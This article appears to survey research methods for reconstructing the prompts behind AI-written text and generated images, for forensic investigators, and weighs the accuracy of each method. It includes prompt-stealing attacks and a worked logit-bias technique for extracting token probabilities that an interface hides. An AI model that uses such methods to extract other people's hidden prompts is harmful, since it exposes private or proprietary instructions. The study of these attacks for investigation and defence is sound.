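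The method recovered about one prompt in ten word for word, and even that may be optimistic. According to the appendix, the researchers first fine-tuned the target model on each collection to make it follow prompts more closely, which probably made its answers more revealing. Output2prompt's BLEU score also varied widely between collections, from 17.6 on one to 82.6 on a set of mathematics questions. Two of the mathematics prompts printed in the paper open with the same sentence, "You are an AI Assistant expertise in math." If most prompts in that set do, an inverter can learn the sentence in training and get credit for it every time, even when the answer gives no sign of it.

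GPT-4o did fairly well for a general chatbot with no special training, and current models may do better, since it dates from 2024. It recovered 6.2% of prompts exactly on a set of conversational requests that were unlike the training prompts and were answered by a larger Llama 2 model. The trained system recovered 6.3%. A strong chatbot is therefore a reasonable starting point for an investigator who lacks the weights or the time to train anything.

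The trained system's accuracy also depends on which model wrote the text. Without further training, it recovered 6.8% of prompts exactly from the larger Llama 2 model, but only 1.7% from a Llama 3 model and 0.9% from Qwen2, an open-weight model from Alibaba.

### Writing from the answer back to the prompt

Suhail and colleagues also work from one answer, but they don't need the weights. Their method, previous-token prediction, trains a model to write backwards, so it can start at the end of the answer and continue back past its beginning into the prompt.

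They first collect text from the target model by giving it each of the roughly 150,000 tokens in its vocabulary, one at a time, and letting it continue to a length of 256 tokens. Then they reverse the order of the tokens, so that "how does it affect the body?" becomes "? body the affect it does how". They train a model from scratch to predict the next token of this reversed text, which is the token that came before it in the original. They use new text in every round of training, which keeps the model from memorising particular passages.

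At this stage, the inverter has seen no real prompts. It then trains on 400 prompts from ShareGPT, each roughly 25 to 30 tokens long, together with the target model's answers. The researchers join each prompt and answer into one reversed text, with the answer first. To reconstruct an unknown prompt, they reverse the answer, let the inverter continue it, and reverse the result. The text collected from the target model is essential, because an inverter trained only on the 400 prompts failed to learn the task.

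The test used another 100 ShareGPT prompts. The main target was a 0.6-billion-parameter version of Alibaba's Qwen3, which is far smaller than the models behind popular chatbots.

| Method | Author of the text | "Exact" | Token F1 | BLEU | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous-token prediction | Qwen3 0.6B Chat | 64.8 | 63.6 | 63.1 | 86.1 |
| output2prompt, best version | Qwen3 0.6B Chat | 25.4 | 21.0 | 40.6 | 89.4 |
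| Previous-token prediction | Llama 2 7B Chat | 17 | 12 | 17 | 84 |

The scores contradict the appendix's definition of "exact" as a check that the two prompts are identical, so the 64.8% in the first row can't be taken as the share of prompts recovered word for word. A prompt recovered word for word has a token F1 of 100, and no prompt can score below zero. The average token F1 should therefore be at least as high as the percentage of prompts recovered exactly, but it is lower in all three rows.

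The "exact" column may instead show the share of tokens that match at the same position in both prompts. Token F1 may also have been counted by position. It should ignore order, but then output2prompt's score of 21.0 is hard to reconcile with its 69.9 on ROUGE-L, which measures how many words two texts share in the same order. Counting by position could explain the gap, because one extra word near the start of a reconstruction would shift every later word out of place. It would also make output2prompt look much worse than it is.

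The share of prompts recovered word for word is unknown. The same reasoning applies to BLEU, so if that column is right, the share is at most 63% for Qwen3 and 17% for Llama 2. The appendix describes many reconstructions with nearly perfect scores, so the method probably recovers a fair number of short prompts exactly or almost exactly when it is well fitted to the target model.

Output2prompt's slightly higher cosine similarity suggests that it captured the general meaning at least as well. Previous-token prediction also did worse when its training prompts came from a different dataset than the test prompts. Its BLEU score on the ShareGPT test was 63.1 after fine-tuning on 400 ShareGPT prompts, but only 25.8 after fine-tuning on 30,000 prompts from Instructions-2M. An investigator would therefore want examples of how people in similar situations write, such as prompts from earlier fraud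 cases.

The inverter can also produce several candidate prompts for one answer. Suhail and colleagues list seven for the answer to a question about how to approach competitors to learn their pricing strategies, and the third is identical to the original question. But all seven are plausible, so an investigator without the original would need some other way to identify the right one.

### Choosing a method

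The four methods make different demands, and this often settles which one an investigator can use.

| Method | Outputs of the same prompt | Training | What it needs from the target model |
|---|---|---|---|
| output2prompt | About 64, though it can run on fewer | 30,000 prompts with 64 answers each | Answers for training, preferably from the same model |
| Reverse Prompt Engineering | 5 | None | Answers to about 230 queries, from the target or a similar model |
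| Invariant latent space | 1 | 15,000 prompts per collection, with 4 answers each | The weights |
| Previous-token prediction | 1 | Text from the target model and 400 prompts | Many generated texts, and its way of dividing text into tokens for exact recovery |

The published scores are not a reliable way to rank these methods. The studies used different prompts, different target models and different ways of calculating cosine similarity, and the two that compared output2prompt with Reverse Prompt Engineering differed on which was better. Most of the target models are also small or several years old. None of the results shows how well these methods would work on a long answer from a current commercial model, which may have generated hidden reasoning before it replied.

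For the fraudulent email, the investigator can use Reverse Prompt Engineering only if they can find several versions of the email that probably came from the same prompt. The invariant latent space method can't be used if a closed model wrote the email. Previous-token prediction could work if the investigator knows which model wrote it and has the resources to generate the training text, about 38 million tokens for each pass through Qwen3's vocabulary. Otherwise, the investigator can ask a strong chatbot for candidate prompts and treat them as leads.

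### Which details survive

Reconstructions usually get the topic right and tend to keep names that the answer repeats. Suhail and colleagues' reconstruction of a request for an advertising campaign correctly named Pinterest and the brand Semilac, but added an extra question at the end. Reconstructions often keep the form of the request too, especially when the answer has to follow it, as with a multiple-choice question, a list or a database query.

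Other instructions disappear. One ShareGPT user asked the base version of Qwen3 about an effect in financial markets. Here are the parts of that prompt beside the reconstruction:

| Part of the request | Original prompt | Reconstruction |
|---|---|---|
| Task | "Fundamental reason" | "a brief explanation of the fundamental reason" |
| Topic | "option expiration effect in equities" | "the expiration effect in equities" |
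| Use | To create "a simple trading strategy" | To exploit the information "in trading" |
| Format | "with code" | No mention |

The paper's excerpt of the answer contains only explanation, with no code. If the model ignored the request for code, no method could have recovered that request from the answer. The reconstruction also includes a request for a brief explanation, which the user did not make.

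Prohibitions are difficult for a similar reason. If a user tells a model not to explain its answer, the only trace is a missing explanation, and the model might have left it out anyway. Li and Klabjan got their worst results on prompts with such restrictions. In one case, the prompt told the model to act as an artist who draws objects in text characters and never explains them. All five answers were the same drawing of a cat. The reconstructed prompt was a request for a drawing of a cat, which fits all five answers but omits most of the original instructions. Mathematics problems were easier because models tend to restate the question as they solve it.

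Some details survive in a weaker or more general form. The examples that Ye and colleagues print include these changes:

- A request for ten emergency supplies lost the number ten.
- A database search for names starting with A became a search for names containing A.
- A question about RNA's role in molecular genetics became "What is the function of RNA?"
- A request for a function that removes an element from an array of integers lost the words "of integers" and gained the words "in Python".

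The mention of Python in the reconstructed prompt probably came from the answer. The model may have chosen that language by itself, but the reconstruction makes it look like the user's request. In the fraud case, the same error could lead an investigator to attribute the 24-hour deadline to the sender when the model had invented it. An investigator with only one email should be cautious about any detail that a model could easily have added.

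A reconstructed prompt sometimes omits the most important detail. When Suhail and colleagues asked GPT-4o the question about competitors' pricing, the answer included a warning that asking competitors directly might break competition law. From this answer, their inverter produced a question about pricing trends and ways to gain market share. The new question is still about pricing but leaves out contacting competitors, which is what a competition authority would want to know about.

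Inverters can also make a prompt look worse than it was. Another user asked whether it was appropriate to coordinate prices with competitors. The reconstruction referred to a product "double-crossing a new venture with a supplier", although the user had mentioned neither a supplier nor a betrayal. Suhail and colleagues treat the example as a success because the two prompts lead to similar answers. In an investigation, such a reconstruction could lead to a false accusation.

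### Detecting machine-written text with an inferred prompt

An inferred prompt can be useful even when it is inaccurate. *IPAD* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2025) uses one to decide whether a language model wrote a text. Its inverter predicts a prompt for the text, whoever wrote it. GPT-3.5 then answers that prompt, and another model compares the new text with the original. If both look like a language model's answers to similar prompts, the system labels the original as machine-written. A simpler version skips the new text and checks only whether the predicted prompt could have produced the original.

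They trained the comparison on essays by students and by language models. When tested on similar essays, the full version detected all of those written by ChatGPT and wrongly flagged 0.3% of those written by students. When the machine-written essays came from other models, it wrongly flagged up to 3.4% of the students' essays.

For other kinds of writing, Chen and colleagues report AUROC, the probability that a detector ranks a random machine-written text as more suspicious than a random human-written one. Guessing gives 50%. The full version averaged 95.7% across scientific abstracts, news articles, stories and reviews, but only 89.3% on reviews. An older detector based on the RoBERTa model averaged 83.0%.

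It also performed well when the researchers disguised the text. Its AUROC on paraphrased text was 95.9%, compared with 82.7% for the simpler version. On essays rewritten by DIPPER, Krishna and colleagues' paraphrasing model, the full version caught 95.4% and the simpler one 75.1%. But the full version's advantage over the older detector was smaller on disguised text. When people had worded their prompts to make the output harder to detect, the full version scored 93.1% and the older detector 92.8%.

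*Once a Response, Always a Response* (2026) describes EchoPrompt, a newer system that uses a similar idea. It tries to restore a hidden prompt before judging the text. In one set of tests involving the Llama 3 8B family, it reached an AUROC of 99.6% on ordinary machine-written text and 98.3% on paraphrases. A competing detector, IRM, did slightly better on the paraphrases, with 99.2%. Results from different papers are hard to compare here too. Another detector, Fast-DetectGPT, scored 97.5% on ordinary text in these tests but averaged only 48.4%, no better than guessing, in Chen and colleagues' comparison.

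Detection rates can be high even when the predicted prompts are inaccurate. On machine-written essays, the prompts from Chen and colleagues' inverter had a cosine similarity of 69 to the originals and a BLEU score of 24. A rough prompt is enough for the comparison because it only has to make GPT-3.5 write on the same subject.

They suggest that showing people the predicted prompt makes the verdict easier to check, and the ten participants in their user study mostly found this more convincing than a score alone. This could be a problem in schools because the inverter produces a prompt for every essay, including those that students wrote themselves. If a student's own essay answers the assignment, the predicted prompt may well resemble the assignment, and a teacher could easily mistake it for what the student typed into a chatbot.

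## Inferring the prompt behind an image

Recovering the prompt behind a picture is harder than writing a rough description of it, because the picture contains none of the user's words and much of its content is due to chance. If the prompt isn't stored in the file, the investigator has to infer it from what the picture shows.

### How a prompt becomes a picture

The image models in most of this research are diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove it in steps until a picture remains. Li, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *EDITOR*, write the process as a formula. In words, it is:

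picture = decode(denoise(encode(prompt), noise))

A text encoder converts the prompt into numbers, which guide the removal of noise, and a decoder turns the result into pixels. The software normally picks new noise for each picture. If a user asks for "a power station on fire", the noise may determine where the chimneys stand and whether there is a car in front. An investigator who ran the exact prompt would therefore probably get a different picture. *Dual Inversion for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2026) argues for recovering the noise as well, because the prompt alone cannot reliably reproduce the picture.

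Different prompts can also produce nearly the same picture. Replacing "sofa" with "couch" may barely change the image, so no method can recover the user's choice of word from it.

Some services also rewrite the prompt before the image model receives it. With DALL·E 3, which OpenAI released in 2023, a language model expanded the user's request, and the developer API returned the expanded text as a "revised prompt". Google has offered a similar step for its Imagen models. If a user typed "a power station on fire", the service might send the image model a prompt for a coal plant at dusk with fire engines in the foreground. A perfect inversion would recover the fire engines, although the user never mentioned them. To find out whether the user or the service added them, an investigator would need a log of both prompts.

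The main words of the request probably survive this step. In *Cross-Modal Prompt Inversion*, Ye, Zhu and colleagues (2025) gave DALL·E 3 prompts written for Stable Diffusion. They report that their inverter recovered nearly all the core keywords from the resulting pictures.

### Early methods

Most methods use CLIP, a pair of encoders that OpenAI trained on pictures and their captions. One encoder converts a picture into a list of numbers, and the other does the same for text. The cosine similarity between the two lists estimates how well the text fits the picture.

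CLIP Interrogator, a free tool, starts with a caption from a model called BLIP. It then compares the picture with a large library of phrases, including artists' names, art movements and media such as oil paint, and adds the phrases that fit best. The result is readable, but Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Towards Effective Prompt Stealing Attack against Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* that the tool scores each phrase separately. It therefore tends to add several versions of the same idea and phrases unrelated to the picture.

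PEZ, from 2023, searches for the prompt token by token. It treats the prompt as a row of embeddings and repeatedly adjusts them to fit the picture better, replacing each one with the embedding of the nearest real token. This kind of replacement distorts the embeddings considerably. Li, Xia and colleagues measured a cosine similarity of only 0.167 between the embeddings before and after it. The resulting prompts are mostly unreadable, like the pseudoprompts found by searches on text models. For a picture of a small plane taking off from a grassy field, PEZ produced a string that included "airplane lands", "nantucket" and some Japanese characters.

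PromptStealer uses a captioning model, fine-tuned on real prompts, to describe the subject and a classifier to pick style terms from a fixed list of 7,672. The classifier can't recover terms outside that list. Zhao and colleagues found that it often predicts terms common in its training data, such as "highly detailed", whether or not they suit the picture.

### Searching with an image model

EDITOR avoids PEZ's replacement step, but it needs the image model's weights. It captions the picture and runs the caption through the text encoder. Then it adjusts the encoder's output, with the noise held fixed, until the generated image matches the target's pixels as closely as possible. Finally, a separate model turns the adjusted output back into words and revises the words several times so that encoding them gives nearly the same output.

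Li, Xia and colleagues tested this on Stable Diffusion 1.5. On 100 pictures from MS COCO, a collection of captioned photographs, EDITOR's prompts had a perplexity of 81, compared with 8,838 for PEZ's. Perplexity measures how unlikely a text is according to a language model, so lower values mean more natural wording. The pictures redrawn from EDITOR's prompts were also somewhat closer to the targets, with a cosine similarity of 79.6, compared with 74.5 for PEZ's.

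Prometheus, the method of Zhao and colleagues, doesn't need the original image model. It works in four steps:

1. BLIP captions the picture, and this caption becomes the first draft of the prompt.
2. BLIP writes another 400 captions at a high temperature. Software extracts noun phrases such as "red car" and phrases of place or time such as "during a sunset", and adds them to PromptStealer's list of style terms.
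3. CLIP ranks each phrase by how much it improves the fit between the draft and the picture. This takes account of what the draft already covers, which CLIP Interrogator does not do.
4. An open-weight image model draws the draft with one more phrase added. If the new picture is sufficiently closer to the target, the phrase stays. The program tries up to 200 phrases.

The process takes about two minutes. The test used 24 pictures from websites that sell prompts, including some made with Midjourney and DALL·E. A reconstruction counted as a success if its cosine similarity to the real prompt was above 80. Prometheus succeeded on 54% to 63% of the pictures, depending on which model generated the image, and the best competing method succeeded on 35% to 38%.

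One of the hidden prompts was "Two Mickey Mice are talking in a concert hall; sculpture, hyperrealistic." The methods recovered different parts of it:

| Method | Characters | Place | Style |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP Interrogator | Two Mickey Mouse statues | A large room | 3D cartoon, Disney, Pixar, the artist Lee Madgwick |
| PromptStealer | Mickey Mouse | A movie theatre | Highly detailed, 8k, Unreal Engine 5 and similar terms |
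| GPT-4o | Two cartoon characters resembling mice | A grand theatre | None |
| Prometheus | Two Mickey Mice, talking | A stage and an auditorium, with an orchestra | Statue, hyper realism |

Prometheus came closest, but it added an orchestra that the prompt did not mention.

Having several pictures helps here too, if they come from variations on one prompt. When Zhao and colleagues had a language model merge the prompts reconstructed from three pictures in the same style, cosine similarity to the real prompt rose from 81.4 to 84.0. In *Reinforcement Learning-Based Prompt Template Stealing for Text-to-Image Models*, Zou (2025) tries to recover the shared template directly, leaving the subject blank. This method could suit an investigation of a campaign that published many pictures in one style.

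### Similar pictures and similar prompts

Researchers score these methods by generating an image from the recovered prompt and comparing it with the target, usually with CLIP, or by comparing the recovered prompt with the original. Someone who wants to copy a picture cares mostly about how well the images match, while an investigator cares mostly about how well the prompts match.

A prompt can produce a picture close to the target without closely matching the real prompt. PH2P, another gradient search over tokens, turned the Mickey Mouse picture into a string that began "minion minion bunny". On the 24 marketplace pictures, with one of the image models, PH2P's prompts scored 59.8 for similarity to the real prompts, while PromptStealer's scored 78.0. But the pictures generated from PH2P's prompts were closer to the targets, scoring 81.5 compared with 77.0 for PromptStealer's.

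Readable prompts can have the same problem. Zhao and colleagues warn that a search guided too closely by the target's appearance will add phrases for details that came from the noise. If the noise put a car in front of the power station, adding "with a parked car" brings the redrawn picture closer to the target but takes the prompt further from what the user typed.

Ye, Zhu and colleagues avoid this by training their inverter on pairs of pictures and prompts and rewarding it only for matching the prompt's wording. The inverter recovered some short prompts word for word, including "A small plane is taking off from a grassy field." Those prompts were MS COCO photo captions, and the inverter had trained on captions of the same kind, an advantage output2prompt also had in its main test.

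### PromptMiner

*PROMPTMINER* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) searches for a prompt by generating pictures and comparing them with the target, without needing the image model's weights. In the first phase, reinforcement learning adjusts a captioning model so that its captions produce pictures more like the target. This mainly recovers the subject. The second phase is based on fuzz testing, in which programmers feed software many altered inputs to find faults. A vision-language model, which handles both pictures and text, alters one of the best candidate prompts so far by rephrasing the subject, adding visible details or changing the style terms. The image model generates a picture from the new prompt, and the program keeps the five prompts whose pictures best match the target. Each phase generates about 100 pictures.

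The tests used four image models: Stable Diffusion 1.5, SDXL-Turbo, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium and FLUX.1 dev. Each generated images from 50 MS COCO captions, 50 Flickr captions, and 50 prompts from Lexica, a search engine for Stable Diffusion prompts. The captions are plain sentences, while Lexica prompts are typically full of style terms. One of the six baselines, VGD, uses a language model to write the prompt, guided by CLIP.

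Averaged over the four image models, the cosine similarities for pictures and prompts were:

| Method | MS COCO: pictures | MS COCO: prompts | Flickr: pictures | Flickr: prompts | Lexica: pictures | Lexica: prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP | 87.0 | 68.0 | 80.9 | 58.8 | 73.9 | 36.4 |
| CLIP Interrogator | 87.7 | 52.5 | 84.6 | 50.0 | 85.4 | 58.7 |
| GPT-4o | 89.1 | 57.4 | 85.3 | 54.1 | 83.2 | 53.5 |
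| PH2P | 65.0 | 4.3 | 62.4 | 3.8 | 64.3 | 17.4 |
| PromptStealer | 87.2 | 66.5 | 81.9 | 57.5 | 78.5 | 59.5 |
| VGD | 79.9 | 41.7 | 76.1 | 34.7 | 76.0 | 47.0 |
| PromptMiner | 94.5 | 69.3 | 91.2 | 61.5 | 90.7 | 59.4 |

PromptMiner's pictures were the closest to the targets on every set and with every image model. They also had the lowest LPIPS, an estimate of how different two pictures look to a person, ranging from 0.303 to 0.450. On Lexica, its picture score was 12 points higher than PromptStealer's, but its prompts were no closer to the real ones. PromptStealer had the advantage of training on Lexica prompts, but the result still shows that a closer picture can be weak evidence of closer wording.

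Picture similarity scores can be high even when the inferred prompt is far from the real one. On MS COCO, PH2P's prompts had almost nothing in common with the real ones, but the pictures generated from them still scored 65 for similarity.

A further test used 50 pictures from DiffusionDB, a collection of real users' prompts and pictures. Li, Zhang and colleagues treated the source model as unknown and redrew the pictures with a different one. PromptMiner again led clearly on pictures, scoring 86.3 against 80.3 for CLIP Interrogator. On prompts it scored 54.5, while GPT-4o, PromptStealer and CLIP Interrogator scored between 54.1 and 54.4. The test is easier than it sounds because DiffusionDB's pictures all come from Stable Diffusion and the researchers redrew them with a model from the same family.

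### PROVE

In *PROVE*, Mallick, Khoshnoodi and Bargal (2026) object that PromptMiner searches for a high CLIP score and is then evaluated with CLIP. Their method generates no images while reconstructing the prompt. A vision-language model captions the image and lists every visible object. A detector locates the objects, and the vision-language model describes each one separately. The program splits these descriptions into short claims, such as "dark brown", and uses CLIP to compare each claim with its part of the image. It drops any claim that fits noticeably worse than the object's name alone. It then derives object counts and positions from the detector's results and combines everything into one text.

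The tests used FLUX.1 dev and Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, with 100 pictures each from MS COCO, Flickr30K and Lexica. The first two sets were real photographs with no prompt to recover, so only Lexica tests prompt recovery directly. In each cell below, the first number is for FLUX and the second for Stable Diffusion. DINO is another measure of similarity between pictures, using a model trained without captions. STEPS is a further search over tokens.

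| Method | DINO | LPIPS (lower is better) | CLIP | Prompt similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP | 53.5 / 48.0 | 0.615 / 0.649 | 75.5 / 74.4 | 28.8 / 30.6 |
| CLIP Interrogator | 60.7 / 58.7 | 0.599 / 0.621 | 79.0 / 84.1 | 32.8 / 35.1 |
| Vision-language model | 62.1 / 62.7 | 0.598 / 0.607 | 77.0 / 82.2 | 46.6 / 47.4 |
| PH2P | 13.7 / 10.1 | 0.700 / 0.727 | 50.7 / 53.2 | 15.4 / 15.4 |
| STEPS | 54.0 / 51.5 | 0.615 / 0.628 | 78.4 / 80.9 | 37.2 / 39.2 |
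| VGD | 46.8 / 42.0 | 0.627 / 0.646 | 76.1 / 76.2 | 40.5 / 41.1 |
| PromptMiner | 74.2 / 59.6 | 0.560 / 0.613 | 89.0 / 82.6 | 46.7 / 48.1 |
| PROVE | 74.1 / 61.1 | 0.560 / 0.612 | 85.3 / 83.7 | 47.0 / 49.3 |

PROVE had the highest prompt similarity, but it beat a vision-language model that simply described the picture by only 0.4 points with FLUX and 1.9 with Stable Diffusion. Asking a current chatbot is therefore a sensible first step for pictures as well as text.

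On the photographs, PROVE beat every baseline on all three picture measures. Its DINO scores were 66.0 and 61.5 on MS COCO, against 57.8 and 59.7 for the vision-language model, and 61.0 and 59.3 on Flickr30K, against 57.3 and 58.7. This makes it good for describing a scene in detail, which is different from recovering a prompt. For one photograph of a bedroom, its description ran to more than 100 words and included the wrinkles in the pillows, a level of detail few people would type. The description also mentioned a ceiling fan in one sentence and two fans in another, so checking each claim had not removed every error.

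Knowing which model made the picture can help. PromptMiner had reached a high DINO score with FLUX, but it scored 59.3 and 61.5 when Mallick and colleagues drew the targets with one model and redrew them with the other. PROVE scored 64.5 and 64.1 in the same tests.

### What an investigator can conclude

The subject and setting are the safest parts of a prompt to reconstruct, mostly because they are visible in the picture. Still, an investigator who sees fire engines in a picture cannot be sure that the user asked for them.

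A recognisable character is good evidence that the user asked for that character, though possibly by description rather than by name. Zhao and colleagues found that GPT-4o often replaced copyrighted characters with general descriptions, as it did with the two mice, so a name missing from a chatbot's reconstruction is weak evidence that the prompt didn't include it. An image model may be able to reproduce a celebrity's face from the name alone. It is much less likely to be able to do this for a private person, so a close likeness of one suggests that the user supplied photographs.

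Broad styles such as "oil painting" or "pixel art" are often recognizable from an image, but artists' names can't be reliably inferred. One Lexica prompt described a female fox in pirate attire in the style of Yoji Shinkawa and Hyung-Tae Kim. PromptMiner recovered the fox, the pirate costume, "dark fantasy" and "concept art", but neither artist. CLIP Interrogator named three artists, all wrong. PROVE leaves out artists' names by design. In a copyright dispute, none of these reconstructions would settle whether the user had asked for an artist's style by name.

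Excluded terms are almost impossible to recover. A picture without people could come from a prompt that excluded them or from one that never mentioned them. A reconstruction may also contain exclusions that the method added. In PromptMiner, Li, Zhang and colleagues use a model to alter candidate prompts and instruct it to include up to two simple negatives, such as "no watermark", so an investigator should not attribute such a phrase to the user.

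Text-only reconstructions also omit reference images. Zhao and colleagues give the example of an artist who attaches their own earlier drafts and asks for a portrait in the same style. The reconstructed prompt might describe that style, but a reader would not know that the drafts existed.

Later editing causes a similar problem, because these methods treat everything in the picture as the result of one prompt. If someone used other software to add a company's logo to the burning power station, the reconstructed prompt would probably include the logo. The same problem arises when a user builds up a picture over several requests, since the reconstruction combines them into a single prompt that the user never typed.

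Minor damage to the picture matters less. Covering pictures with a repeated text watermark reduced PromptMiner's prompt similarity on Lexica only from 59.1 to 58.3. Deliberate interference can have a larger effect. When Zhao and colleagues made nearly invisible changes to pictures to mislead the captioning model, Prometheus's success rate fell from 62.5% to 27.8%. It rose to 67.9% with a different version of the captioning model, so an investigator who suspects such interference should try several captioning models.

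All of these methods also produce prompts for genuine photographs, as PROVE did for 200 of them, so a plausible prompt is not evidence that a picture came from an AI model.

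## Using token probabilities to recover a prompt

An inverter given a model's token probabilities recovers many more prompts word for word than one given only the finished text. In the best results for one older model, it recovered more than half of short prompts exactly. However, few outsiders can get these probabilities from the leading commercial models.

### Traces of the prompt in unlikely tokens

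In their synonym experiment, Morris and colleagues used two measures to show that a changed word leaves traces mostly in the probabilities of unlikely tokens. KL divergence, which gives most weight to likely tokens, fell almost to zero further along in the passage. The other measure, which counts how many digits change when each probability is stored as 16 binary digits, stayed well above zero.

These traces persist because the model calculates every token's logit from the same hidden state. If a word in the prompt changes the hidden state, nearly all the logits move a little, including those of tokens unrelated to the subject. For example, "bicycle" is a very improbable answer to a question about Colombia's capital or its largest city, but its probability would differ slightly between the two questions.

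### The first inverter for probabilities

The inverter that Morris and colleagues built in 2023 is a version of T5, the small language model that output2prompt also uses. T5 normally reads a row of embeddings, each with 768 numbers. Llama 2 has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, so each step of its output gives 32,000 log-probabilities. The researchers cut this list into 42 pieces of 768 numbers, padding the last with zeros. A small neural network processed each piece, and T5 read the results as if they were 42 words. The researchers trained the inverter on Instructions-2M to write the prompt that had produced the log-probabilities.

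An inverter that read token probabilities recovered 26.6% of prompts exactly from the base version of Llama 2 7B and 23.4% from the chat version. An inverter that read only one text answer from the chat version recovered none. This comparison understates how much text can reveal, since output2prompt later came close to the rate achieved with probabilities by reading many answers to each prompt.

The inverter was poor at recovering names. Morris and colleagues put personal details from two sets of biographies into prompts and counted how many the inverter recovered. With the chat version, it recovered 84% of countries in one set and 76% in the other, but at most 6% of first names and 2% of last names. For instance, it reconstructed a question about whether Andrejs Kisins likes dogs as a question about André. An investigator could probably learn which country a prompt mentioned but not which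 person.

The inverter also needed most of the list. In a smaller version of the experiment, its BLEU score fell from 38.5 with all 32,000 probabilities to 21.4 with only the 1,000 highest, although those 1,000 held 98% of the total probability on average. The score fell to 8.0 with the 100 highest and 4.6 with the ten highest. This is a problem for outsiders, because commercial interfaces that report log-probabilities usually report only a few.

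### Measuring probabilities that an interface hides

If an interface accepts a logit bias and always picks the most probable token, repeated queries can reveal token probabilities that it does not report. The hidden prompt must also stay in place for every query.

Take the toy model from earlier, which gives Bogotá a logit of 5, Medellín 2.5 and Cali 1.5. An investigator who sees only the answer "Bogotá" can add a bias to Medellín and ask again:

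1. With a bias of 2, Medellín's logit rises to 4.5 and the answer is still Bogotá.
2. With a bias of 4, it rises to 6.5 and the answer changes to Medellín. The gap between the two logits is therefore between 2 and 4.
3. With a bias of 3, the answer is again Medellín, so the gap is between 2 and 3.

Each further query halves the range, which narrows toward 2.5. The same search for Cali gives a gap of 3.5. Since the three probabilities must add up to one, we can calculate from these gaps that they are about 90%, 7% and 3%.

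The search is slow for a real model's vocabulary because it takes one query per token for each binary digit of precision. Measuring the probabilities of Llama 2's 32,000 tokens to 16 binary digits would take about 512,000 queries for one step of output.

Finding a token's original probability is much faster if the interface also reports the probabilities of the top tokens after applying the bias. Morris and colleagues show that one query per token, plus one to start, is then enough, because a bias of *b* multiplies a token's odds by *e* to the power of *b*. With a bias of 5, for example, Medellín's reported probability would be about 92%, or odds of 11.8 to one. Dividing by *e*⁵, or about 148, gives the original odds of 0.08 to one, a probability of about 7%.

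Without a logit bias, an investigator could only sample many answers and count the tokens. Morris and colleagues compared this method with the logit-bias search on their own copy of Llama 2, set up to behave like a restricted interface. The search extracted useful probabilities in fewer queries because sampling almost never produces unlikely tokens.

### Compressing the probabilities without loss

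The 2023 method used probabilities from only one step, since each further step would have added another 32,000 numbers. Nazir and colleagues' 2025 method, prompt inversion from logprob sequences (PILS), uses many steps by compressing each step's probabilities to roughly the size of the model's hidden state, which is 4,096 numbers for Llama 2 7B.

This compression loses nothing, and the proof takes four steps:

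1. Each logit is a weighted sum of the numbers in the hidden state, and each token has its own fixed set of weights.
2. Softmax divides *e* to the power of each logit by the same total. The log-probability of a token is therefore its logit minus the logarithm of that total.
3. Subtracting one token's log-probability from another's cancels the total, because it is the same for both. What remains is the difference between their logits, which is also a weighted sum of the numbers in the hidden state.
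4. Each such difference, called a log-ratio, gives one linear equation about the hidden state. If the hidden state has *D* numbers, *D* independent equations determine it completely. The hidden state in turn determines every logit and therefore every probability.

So *D* + 1 log-probabilities, for *D* tokens and one reference token, contain all the information in the full list.

A small case shows how this works. Suppose the hidden state is (1, 2) and the vocabulary has four tokens. The last column subtracts the fourth token's log-probability from each of the others:

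| Token | Weights | Logit | Probability | Log-probability | Log-ratio to the fourth token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | (1, 0) | 1 | 8.7% | −2.44 | 1 |
| Second | (0, 1) | 2 | 23.7% | −1.44 | 2 |
| Third | (1, 1) | 3 | 64.4% | −0.44 | 3 |
| Fourth | (0, 0) | 0 | 3.2% | −3.44 | 0 |

The log-ratios of the first two tokens are 1 and 2, which together are the hidden state. The third token adds no information, even though it is the most probable, because its logit is always the sum of the first two.

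The weights in a real model are less convenient. If the first two tokens had weights of (1, 1) and (1, −1), their log-ratios would be 3 and −1. Someone who knew the weights could still solve for the hidden state's values, 1 and 2. PILS doesn't need this step because the log-ratios combine those values in the same way for every prompt, so the inverter can learn to interpret the log-ratios directly.

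The compression fails if the chosen tokens give redundant equations. With weights of (1, 0) and (2, 0), the log-ratios would be 1 and 2 again, but neither would depend on the second number in the hidden state. Nazir and colleagues found that the inverter did better with *D* + 100 random tokens than with the first *D* tokens in the vocabulary, probably because some of those first tokens had nearly redundant weights.

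These results don't necessarily contradict the earlier finding that an inverter needs most of the list. Morris and colleagues kept the most probable tokens, which change from prompt to prompt, while PILS measures the same tokens every time. A list of the 1,000 highest probabilities is also too short to determine a hidden state of 4,096 numbers.

The compression also reduces the number of hidden probabilities an investigator has to measure. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, one step would require about 4,600 log-probabilities instead of 100,277, so an investigator could measure 21 steps with fewer log-probabilities than the earlier method needed for one.

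### How many prompts PILS recovers

PILS also uses T5 as its inverter. A small network converts each compressed list to T5's input format. T5 then processes the lists in order and generates the prompt. Nazir and colleagues trained PILS on Instructions-2M, with the target model always choosing the most probable token. Training took about a week on four graphics cards.

With only one step of output, PILS recovered 27.0% of prompts exactly on the base version of Llama 2, about the same as the earlier method's 26.6%. This is good evidence that the compression works in practice and not only in theory. The large improvement came from using more steps.

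The tests used three sets of prompts. One was a held-out part of Instructions-2M, so these prompts resembled the training data. Another was Alpaca Code, a set of programming requests. The third came from conversations that Anthropic collected to train models to be helpful and harmless, and it includes many toxic requests. The table shows the share of prompts that each method recovered word for word:

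| Target model | Method | Instructions-2M | Alpaca Code | Helpful and harmless |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 Chat | PILS | 51.1% | 60.5% | 13.0% |
| Llama 2 Chat | output2prompt | 21.1% | 16.9% | 1.2% |
| Llama 2 Chat | Morris and colleagues, best version | 23.4% | 8.2% | 6.6% |
| Llama 2 base | PILS | 51.2% | 48.1% | 35.4% |
| Llama 3 Instruct | PILS | 32.6% | 21.6% | 5.1% |

The top row uses 64 steps of output, and the other PILS rows use 32. With 32 steps and the same training as those rows, PILS recovered 45.4%, 56.7% and 9.9% of Llama 2 Chat's prompts.

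Accuracy generally falls as prompts become less like the training data, but the code prompts to Llama 2 Chat are an exception. They may have been somewhat familiar, since Instructions-2M contains tens of thousands of other coding prompts. Llama 2 Chat also tends to repeat such requests in its answers. When one prompt asked for a Python script "to find the average of numbers stored in an array", the answer began by describing the script in nearly the same words.

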